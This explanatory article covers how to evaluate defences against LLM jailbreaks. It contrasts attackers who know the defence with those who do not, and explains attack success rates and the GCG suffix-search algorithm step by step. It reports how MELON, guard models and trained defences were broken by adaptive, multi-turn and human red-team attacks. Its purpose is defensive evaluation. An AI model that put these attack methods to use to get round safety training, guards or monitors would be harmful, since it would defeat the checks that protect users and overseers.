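# Informed and uninformed attackers in the evaluation of defences against LLM jailbreaks

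## Jailbreaks, defences and what an attacker may know

Companies that offer a large language model (LLM) to the public train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers have published dozens of jailbreaks since 2023, along with a smaller number of defences. People who propose a defence normally test it by attacking it, and the result depends heavily on the attacker they choose. A defence can look close to perfect against an uninformed attacker, who does not know which defence is in place or how it works, and still fail against an informed attacker, who knows how it works.

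### Two problems that share their attacks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the system's main user, intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads cause it to act against its user's request. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise her email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A third party wrote that instruction, and following it would harm the user.

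Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and the data it works on as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises builders to use ordinary, non-LLM code to limit what a hijacked system can do.

The terms for these attacks are not settled. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user and "indirect prompt injection" for attacks like the poisoned email. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLMs, complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Before using a study's numbers, it helps to check whether it tested jailbreaking or prompt injection.

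Many studies test both jailbreaks and prompt injections, because a search algorithm built for one needs only a new target to work on the other. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances of an older machine learning problem, finding inputs that make a model misbehave. Experiments on prompt injection are therefore good evidence about how to test a jailbreak defence. They are weaker evidence about how well a particular jailbreak defence works, because an injector usually controls only part of the input, and some injection tests count an attack as successful if the model prints a fixed, harmless word.

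### The main kinds of defence

The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by whether they modify the protected model, while another, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts them by the stage at which they act, from screening the input to filtering the reply. Five kinds of defence cover most cases for someone planning a test.

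The defence that requires the fewest resources is a defensive prompt, which is extra text placed around the input that leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, Prompt Sandwiching, a defence against prompt injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on the user's task.

Training against attacks changes the model itself. StruQ, also built to counter prompt injection, puts markers between the user's request and the data, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples) to follow instructions in the request and ignore any in the data. Circuit Breakers is a trained defence aimed mainly at jailbreaks. Trained defences are expensive to apply to new models because each model needs its own training.

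A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. When it flags a text, the system returns a stock refusal. PromptGuard is a small guard model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A guard strict enough to catch a well-disguised attack will also block some harmless text.

Some defences check the main model's internal states while it runs. One of them, JBShield, has a detector that uses hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt, to flag prompts that look like jailbreak attempts. Only a defender with access to those numbers can use the detector.

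Finally, a company might layer defences, with a guard model on the inputs, a safety-trained model behind it, and another guard on the outputs. If each layer let through one attack in ten, one in a thousand would pass all three if they failed independently, but one in ten would pass if they all failed on the same inputs. NIST warns that LLM-based detectors may have failures correlated with those of the models they monitor, so a defender cannot simply multiply the rates.

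### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, that succeed. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each attack succeeded. In the jailbreak procedure that Xu and colleagues set out, the attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would refuse into a jailbreak prompt, and the model replies. The judge then compares the reply with the original request rather than the transformed prompt, which may disguise what the attacker wanted.

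The ASR depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per request. In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator makes 10 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Sixty of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 30 different requests, so the ASR is 6% per attempt and 30% per request. Both figures are correct, but if a paper reports only one of them without its unit, readers can't tell which it is.

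Suppose another evaluator tests the same defence with a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts collected before the test, and none of 1,000 attempts works. A third evaluator, also testing that defence, rewrites the prompt after every refusal and succeeds on 70 of the 100 requests. An ASR always measures a defence and an attacker together, even when only the defence appears in the headline.

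Xu and colleagues point out that a defence can also achieve a low ASR by always returning a safe-looking but uninformative answer, so a test has to check whether the model still answers ordinary requests usefully.

### Knowledge, access, feedback and budget

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. People often shorten it to one word, such as "white-box" or "strong", which can mean at least four different things. The table gives an invented attacker for each.

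| What the attacker has | What it consists of | Someone who has it and lacks the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | Its design, and perhaps its prompts, code or training data | A person who has read the paper on the defence, plants one handwritten instruction in a web page, and never learns what the model did with it |
| White-box access | The model's weights, internal states and gradients | A student with downloaded weights and a laptop, who has never used the commercial product built on them and does not know that it adds a guard model |
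| Feedback | Replies, refusals or scores that come back from the defended system | A chatbot user who rewords a refused request a few times in one evening |
| A large budget | Queries, computation, money or working hours | A group that sends millions of stored prompts in a single batch, with no idea what protects the model, and reads the replies only at the end |

Even the standards literature conflates some of these concepts. NIST lists an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge, but its definition of a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system and also includes adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence, and the attacker can base those changes on knowledge of the design or just on the system's responses. Someone with only a chat window can therefore mount one. That person has black-box access, which means they can send inputs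 and see outputs, sometimes with output scores.

The cleanest comparison of attacks with and without knowledge of the defence comes from a test of MELON, a prompt injection defence. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the model makes the same tool call (an action such as sending a message) in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with an automated search that had feedback and a large budget throughout. Without explicit knowledge of the defence, the search already reached an attack success rate of 76%. With the MELON paper and code, it reached 95%, because it could write injections that took effect only in the normal run.

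An attacker with white-box access to a model can still fail if the attack isn't designed to evade the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that uses the model's internal states to search for text that suppresses refusal. JBShield can still detect the attack when it succeeds in suppressing refusal, because the attack's objective doesn't take the detector into account. An attacker may also have the main model's weights but know nothing about the guard in front of it.

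Attackers can receive different amounts of feedback. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a black-box attacker who sees scores for each possible output from one who sees only the finished text. Xu and colleagues' catalogue of jailbreaks records access and feedback in separate columns, and attacks that need the same access can need different feedback. PAIR, in which one LLM keeps refining a prompt for another, and CipherChat, which puts the request into a cipher, both work with black-box access, but only PAIR depends on the target's replies. White-box access brings some feedback with it, because a person who holds the weights can run the model privately. They may still lack any response from the complete system, including its filters.

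Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a large amount of computation at every level of access, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run these models) can break it in 24 hours. That standard seems right for a claim of robustness. A company might reasonably settle for making attacks expensive, but it should then state how much an attack costs.

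### GCG, the standard automated attack

Many defence papers test against the same algorithm, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced for jailbreaks. It needs white-box access. It leaves the attacker's prompt p alone and looks for a suffix s, a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to add after it, such that the model gives a chosen target reply y*. In symbols, the attacker chooses s to maximise

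log P(y* | p, s),

the log of the probability that the model produces y* after reading p followed by s. The model produces its reply one token at a time, so this is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y*, each given everything before it.

In a jailbreak, y* is a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it, rather than the harmful content itself. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to fulfil the request. The opening includes the restatement because a search that aimed only for an agreeable first word could succeed by changing the subject.

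The search goes as follows.

1. Start from some suffix, by default a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at every position in the suffix. This estimates, for each token in the vocabulary, how much swapping it in at that position would help. Keep a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw a batch of candidate suffixes at random, each of which differs from the current one by a single swap from the shortlists.
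4. Run the model on every candidate, compute the true value of the objective, and keep the best.
5. Repeat from the second step until the model gives y* as its most likely reply, or until the steps run out, in which case the attack has failed.

The checking in the fourth step is necessary because text is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by a tiny amount and follow the gradient smoothly, but no token lies halfway between two words. The gradient therefore gives only a local estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another. An attacker can't try every suffix either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. Even so, they consider gradient attacks on LLMs unreliable.

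The starting suffix matters because the search moves one token at a time and can get stuck. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that starting from a suffix chosen to carry over between harmful questions led to faster progress than starting from random tokens. Defences can make the search harder. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a toy version of the jailbreak problem, in which the model must never write the word "purple", and found that GCG sometimes needed longer suffixes, more steps and even a handwritten start. Breaking three models trained against attacks required suffixes of 100 to 300 tokens and between 500 and 3,000 steps, and finding each string took an average of 12 hours on one GPU. An evaluator who had stopped at the usual 20 tokens and 500 steps might well have concluded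 that the defence worked. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, note that nobody has a principled way to find a good start. Their own audit takes one from checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved partway through training.

Standard GCG is also uninformed, because its objective, log P(y* | p, s), has no term for a guard model or any other filter. The suffixes it finds tend to be gibberish, and Yi and colleagues observe that a defence that screens for improbable text rejects them easily. An attacker running unmodified GCG therefore has white-box access, feedback and some budget, but uses no knowledge of the defence.

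### An ASR near zero

Low reported ASRs have often proved unreliable in this field. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had near-zero ASRs in their original papers, but adaptive attacks then broke most of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper, warns that LLM research risks repeating a cycle from earlier work on adversarial robustness, in which researchers published flawed defences and corrected evaluations came later. NIST also cautions that current tests may underestimate what attackers could do with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

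Still, a defence that really worked would also produce an ASR near zero. A reader who sees only the ASR cannot distinguish that defence from one whose test attacker had stale prompts, a bad starting suffix or too few steps. What can a reader conclude from a reported ASR near zero, and what must they first know about the attacker?

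## Deciding how much the test attacker knows

An ASR near zero shows that one particular attacker failed. How far that result applies to other attackers depends a great deal on what the tested attacker knew about the defence, so an evaluator should decide how much the attacker will know before choosing any attack.

### Zero, limited and perfect knowledge

The usual grades of knowledge come from research on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors for adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The detectors do much the same job for a classifier as a guard model does for an LLM. Carlini and Wagner tested them against three attackers:

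- A zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the unprotected classifier and doesn't know that a detector is in place.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can search for images that fool the classifier and the detector together.

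The grades describe only what the attacker knows about the defence. Even the zero-knowledge attacker in this study could compute gradients on the classifier. By the same standard, someone who runs unmodified GCG on a guarded LLM is a zero-knowledge attacker.

A zero-knowledge attacker treats every LLM defence alike, as if it weren't there. The other two grades depend on the kind of defence.

| Defence | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
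|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | Knows that the developer adds a reminder after the input, but not its wording | Has the exact text and its position |
| Training against attacks | Knows the training method and can train a similar model | Has the defended model's weights |
| Guard model | Knows what kind of classifier screens the text and can train a substitute | Has the guard's weights and the score at which it flags a text |
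| Detector that reads internal states | Knows which states the detector uses and can fit one to other prompts | Has the main model's weights, the fitted detector and its threshold |
| Several layers | Knows some layers in detail and others only by type, or not at all | Has all of this for every layer |

The results depended heavily on how much the attacker knew. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than before. Against tailored attacks, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

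Carlini and Wagner also explain how the three tests relate, which can save an evaluator some work. The zero-knowledge test takes little effort and should come first, since a defence that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers. If the defence passes, the perfect-knowledge test comes next. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only when the uninformed attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds, because only that combination leaves it unclear how much the defence depends on secrecy. To run it, the evaluator trains a substitute for the defence, attacks the substitute, and checks whether the same inputs work on the real one.

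Many papers describe the attacker as "white-box" or "black-box", but these labels are unreliable. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences on machine learning attacks and defences. They found one "gray-box" attacker who knew about as much as another paper's "white-box" attacker. They recommend naming each component and describing the attacker's knowledge of it as perfect, limited or zero. A jailbreak study could then report "perfect knowledge of the model, zero knowledge of the output guard", which amounts to limited knowledge of the whole system.

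### Every test gives a lower bound

A little notation makes it clearer what a test can establish. Let T be a threat model and A(T) the set of attacks it allows. For a harmful goal g, let S(a, g) be 1 if attack a achieves g despite the defence, and 0 if it doesn't. The defence's true vulnerability under T is then

V(T) = the average over goals g of max S(a, g), with the maximum taken over all attacks a in A(T).

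V(T) is the share of goals for which at least one permitted attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the worst case for image classifiers in a similar way, and adds that it usually can't be computed exactly. An evaluator tries only a handful of attacks from a vast set, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on V(T), leaving aside sampling error and judges that count harmless replies as successes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls reported robustness scores "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)", since the error makes the defence look stronger than it is.

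Suppose a second threat model, T′, differs from T only in that the attacker knows more. Every attack in A(T) is also in A(T′), because an attacker who knows how a defence works can ignore that knowledge and do what an uninformed attacker would do. So V(T′) ≥ V(T), meaning that more knowledge can never lower the true vulnerability.

Measured success rates can be lower for an informed attacker than for an uninformed one. For example, an uninformed attack might succeed on 12% of requests and an attack designed around the defence on 4%. The developer can't report 4% as the vulnerability to informed attackers, because an informed attacker could use the uninformed attack and reach 12%. When a defence looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, Gilmer and colleagues call the pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

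A tailored attack can do worse than a simple one for several reasons. It may rest on a wrong guess about the defence's weak point. Its search may get stuck, because an input that gets past both the model and a guard is harder to find. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to include a detector in the attack's objective often made the detector look much more robust than it was.

In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. They compared single-turn jailbreaks, where the attacker sends one prompt, with multi-turn jailbreaks, where the attacker can reword a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The two attackers differ in the feedback they get, not in what they know. The multi-turn attacker should still do at least as well as the single-turn one, because it can stop after one message, but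 the study contains a result that goes the other way.

Single-turn ASRs ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% and multi-turn ASRs from 7.9% to 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that GPT-5.4's ASR rose from the low single digits in single-turn attacks to nearly 25% in multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 18% to 73%. All three Amazon Nova models had lower ASRs in multi-turn attacks than in single-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the 15 models, at about 8%, although its single-turn ASR was 34% according to Parsers VC's *Frontier AI Models Vulnerable to Multi-Turn Attacks*.

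Nova 2 Lite probably had a lower multi-turn rate because the multi-turn attacks left out whatever had worked in a single prompt. Help Net Security reports that three procedures dominated the single-turn results (Imposter AI, Soft Paraphrase and System Prompts), while role-play, gradual escalation and three other families of strategy accounted for most of the multi-turn results. The single-turn rate of 34% isn't a strict lower bound on the model's multi-turn vulnerability, since the two tests used different attacks and may have used different requests. Still, a buyer who picked Nova 2 Lite for its multi-turn rate of 8% would be making a mistake. Cisco recommends that a person review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which covers more than half of those it tested.

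A gap in the expected direction can also be misleading. *APort Vault* (2026) counted payments that an AI agent made without permission, which is neither a standard jailbreak test nor a standard prompt injection test. Attacks built on forged receipts produced 1 such payment in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Extra turns made little difference to any other family of attacks, so an overall multi-turn figure would mostly have reflected the forged-receipt attacks.

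An evaluator can tighten the lower bound on the share of requests that can be broken by running several attacks and counting a request as broken if any of them breaks it. If a simple attack breaks requests 1 to 10 out of 100 and a tailored attack breaks requests 6 to 20, the evaluator should report 20%, not the 15% from the tailored attack alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends combining attacks in the equivalent way for images.

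### The case for an attacker who knows the design

Because V(T) depends on the threat model, evaluators have to decide how much the test attacker knows. Security engineers have argued about this since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the idea as "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how this became the standard view in computer security. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and say it isn't reasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access.

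There are good reasons to apply it to LLMs as well. Researchers publish many of the defences that companies might adopt, often with code. An attacker who reads the paper can do better than one who hasn't, as happened with MELON. Employees and contractors change jobs and take their knowledge of unpublished designs with them. Users can also infer much about a defence from how the system behaves, for instance when it gives the same stock refusal to very different requests. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, so a defence may stay in use for years after its design first leaks.

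Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets, such as the key used with a published encryption algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace if it leaks, and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. A random marker that the developer generates afresh for each conversation could meet both conditions. The wording of a defensive prompt is easy to replace, but a user might get the model to repeat it. The weights of a safety-trained model are not easy to replace, because that requires another round of training.

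Carlini and colleagues go further and see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They note that Carlini and Wagner used the zero-knowledge test only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this explicit, and discourage others from citing their paper in support of that threat model. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to an attacker with complete knowledge implies robustness to one without it, but the converse doesn't hold.

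### The case for a realistic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, make the best case for the other side. They argue that real attackers use simple, cheap methods and that a company with a limited security budget should prepare for those first. Their main evidence comes from 9,174 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about half of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names and used other tricks, some of them decades old, and nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient.

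They also think secrecy helps the defender. Facebook's spam defences, which they describe from the inside, have four layers, covering automation, account access, activity and content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the automation layer blocks the rapid querying that many published attacks need. Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, not to using it as one measure among several.

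If secrecy and cost keep most attackers away, a worst-case test could lead a company to spend its money badly. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include what an attack costs the attacker and what a countermeasure costs the defender. They defend research on defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are common. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger system. The argument continues in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) maintains that outsiders have neither the gradients nor the query access that academic attacks require.

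Gilmer and colleagues give the best-known example of misdirected effort. In several papers, a hypothetical attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and hardening the classifier against tiny changes would not prevent it.

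### Weighing the two

The evidence about real attackers is weaker than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it excluded any attack good enough to cause a confident misclassification. The researchers admit they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients more bluntly, with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

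An attacker without gradients can also be dangerous. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors while seeing only each detector's score. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, one of them with 320 queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that attackers don't compute gradients by modelling an attacker who runs a search much like GCG's but picks the changes to try at random. An evaluator of a jailbreak defence can use the same kind of search to test it without gradients.

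The stop sign example also shows that realism can call for a stronger attacker, at least in what the attacker is allowed to do. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers restrict the attacker to tiny changes, a limit no real attacker would accept. The LLM equivalent would be a test that allows only a 20-token suffix, when a real user can rewrite the whole prompt.

Jailbreaks also differ from phishing in how easily they can be reused, which seems to favour testing with an informed attacker. A jailbreak is usually just text, so once one skilled person has found and posted it, thousands of people with no skill can paste it into a chat window. The typical attacker may therefore know nothing about the defence but use a jailbreak found by someone who does.

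The two camps disagree more about the purpose of the tests than about the tests themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should evaluate defences against attackers with perfect knowledge. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence for one spam filter, whose model outsiders can't reach, needs a very different evaluation from a worst-case study. A company can reasonably count secrecy as an obstacle to attackers, but it should say how long it expects the secret to last and also test against informed attackers to find out what happens once the secret is out.

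### What an attacker can do with replies alone

Much of the case for a realistic attacker rests on the assumption that attackers can't do much without inside knowledge. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how much they can do using only the defender's replies. It has LLMs attack other LLMs in 21 scenarios, most of which involve prompt injection or leaks of private data. None is a standard jailbreak. In one, the attacker tries to get a paper accepted by inserting a forged change to a reviewer's score into the author's rebuttal. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender starts each round afresh.

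Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 battles. Jain and colleagues then scored the same transcripts at different cutoffs, so only the number of rounds changed while the scenarios, models and scoring stayed the same.

| Defender | Share of battles lost in round 1 | Share lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
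| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures depend on where the test stopped.

More rounds also mean more attempts, and an attacker might succeed through repetition alone. To test this, Jain and colleagues gave two attackers 15 attempts each on three scenarios. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while the other won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that most of the gain came from feedback. However, the first attacker also received feedback from the scorer, which most real attackers don't get.

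The benchmark's results also suggest that an informed attacker may do worse than an uninformed one. The attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender remembered earlier rounds. It fell again, to 15%, when Jain and colleagues gave the attacker instructions tailored to a defender with memory. A developer who ran only the tailored attack would have reported about half the success rate that the untailored attack achieved.

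Successful attacks were also specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 winning battles unchanged, the inputs worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. An attacker who learns from one model's replies seems to find weaknesses that prompts collected on another model would mostly miss.

### Matching the attacker to the claim

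Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, partly so that an experiment could prove its claims false. A developer can therefore write down the claim first and then choose an attacker who could refute it. The table gives such an attacker for seven common claims. Passing the test in any row still gives only a lower bound on the defence's vulnerability.

| What the developer wants to claim | What the attacker must know | What else the attacker needs |
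|---|---|---|
| It stops attacks already in circulation | Nothing about the defence | An up-to-date collection of published attacks, run unchanged |
| It slows down ordinary users | Nothing at the start | Replies from the complete system and hours of rewording, with the time per success reported |
| It works while its details stay secret | The kind of defence and how the developer built it, but not its prompts, weights or thresholds | Replies from the complete system, and the computation to build a substitute and attack it |
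| It works although the design is public | The design, the code and any fixed prompts | Replies, a large budget and attacks made for this defence |
| It works even if the weights leak | Everything, including the weights and thresholds of every component | White-box access, a large budget and attacks that target all the components together |
| Adding it makes an existing system safer | The same amount about both versions of the system, at the grade the developer claims | A separate search against each version, with equal budgets |
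| It is robust, with no qualification | Everything | All of these attacks, with a request counted as broken if any one of them succeeds |

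## Testing with fixed attack sets, and why it overstates robustness

The claim that a defence stops attacks already in circulation is the easiest to test. An evaluator runs every prompt in a fixed attack set through the defended system and counts the successes. In the earlier notation, this gives the maximum of S(a, g) over a short list of attacks that nobody adjusts to the defence, whereas V(T) is the maximum over everything in A(T).

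### How a static test works and what it is good for

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) ran a large test of this kind on 15 guardrails, most of them guard models or other filters. They pooled public datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts, removed duplicates, and tested the guardrails on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts. Including harmless prompts exposes any guardrail that blocks everything. The team also held some datasets out of training entirely, to test its own classifiers on unfamiliar data.

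Static tests have at least three uses. A developer can rerun the same list of attacks after every change to a model or guard to find out within hours whether an old attack has started working again. A buyer can compare products, since every product faces the same prompts. And a tester can reject a weak defence quickly. In the IBM test, a filter that blocks improbable text caught only 9.1% of the malicious prompts, so a tester can rule it out as a general jailbreak defence without designing a clever attack.

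High scores are harder to interpret. Small classifiers did about as well as guardrails that need far more computation, and Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations. The public datasets may cover the range of real jailbreaks, so that a small classifier is enough, or they may be too narrow to reveal any advantage the larger guardrails have. The evidence below mostly favours the second explanation.

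### Attacks the defence has already seen

Developers train guard models on public jailbreaks, and evaluators often test them on public jailbreaks too. A guard can then score well by recognising familiar prompts. A drop in accuracy on unpublished prompts is a sign of this.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested for this in ten guard models, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or corporate security testing. The table gives six of the results.

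| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

These drops can mislead, because accuracy also counts harmless prompts that a guard correctly allows. About 500 of the public prompts were ordinary chats, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it detects new attacks as well as old ones. This seems to have happened with LlamaGuard-3-8B. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate fell little, if at all. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3Guard-8B's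 detection rate fell from about 90% to about a third, so its drop is real.

It's less clear why Qwen3Guard-8B did so badly. Besides being unpublished, the new prompts were better disguised than most of the public ones, and their author may have favoured styles he expected to work. Young accepts that the results can't prove the guards had trained on the test prompts, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of familiarity should write new prompts in the same style as the old ones.

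The IBM test comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity, because the team knew exactly what its classifiers had trained on. A simple classifier based on individual words caught 61.8% of malicious prompts from familiar datasets and 39.6% from unfamiliar ones. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, caught 91.7% and 74.7%, and one built on the related model DeBERTa caught 96.3% and 91.0%. Familiarity can therefore inflate a score a lot or only a little, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each guard.

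Young recommends ranking guards by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, which would put Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first. That criterion seems wrong on its own, because a guard that guessed at random would lose no accuracy. Accuracy on new prompts matters more than the size of the drop, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right about half the time on those prompts. It also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

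### Attacks made for older models

Attack prompts also become less effective over time, because developers can train later models to refuse a jailbreak once it is public. Strings that a search found on one model may never have worked well on another. The GCG strings in the IBM test came from a search on Vicuna 13B, an old open model, and one of Young's public collections dates from 2022 and 2023. Jain and colleagues found that even successful attacks on current models can fail when replayed against different targets.

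An evaluator can detect stale attacks by running the same list with the defence switched off. If the undefended model already refuses all 100 prompts, the defended system will probably also have a 0% attack success rate, whatever the defence does. A fall from 60% to 2% is some evidence that the defence works, but the 2% alone might be the result of testing an old list on a new model.

### One message at a time

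Many test sets consist of single prompts, but a real user can keep talking. A sign of this limitation is that every attack in the test ends after one message, or that no person took part.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much such tests can miss. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, hired experienced red teamers (people paid to test a system by attacking it) to attack four defended models through a chat window. The red teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o all accepted it.

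The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences. For CYGNET, the fourth defence and a closed model, they quoted the developers' own results, so that row is a weaker comparison. The table gives the ASR per request.

| Defence | Human attackers, multi-turn | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (the Circuit Breakers method) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
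| LAT (training against disturbances to internal states) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (training to refuse partway through a reply) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against CYGNET, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated attacks had single-digit success rates. The same was true of LAT if each automated attack is counted separately. People often summarise the whole study this way, but humans did not reach 70% against RR, and automated attacks had already succeeded often against DERTA.

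The ranking of the defences also changed. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against human attackers, so a buyer who compared the two on single-turn tests would have picked the one that people broke more often.

Li and colleagues warn against attributing the gap entirely to multi-turn conversation. The human attackers also had skill, several attempts and a choice of sampling temperatures, and they cost far more than the automated attacks. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but nobody tested the same people with a single turn. They also adapted to the defence, which a list of attacks written in advance can't do. Some noticed that RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, and changed their wording to avoid them.

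In 2024 the team had few automated multi-turn attacks to choose from and left out the most relevant one because its code wasn't available. Researchers have since built several more.

- *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an ASR of 86% for an automated attacker with five turns, against 35% with one.
- *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran automated multi-turn attacks on ten recent large models, and 79 of 100 harmful requests succeeded against at least eight of them.
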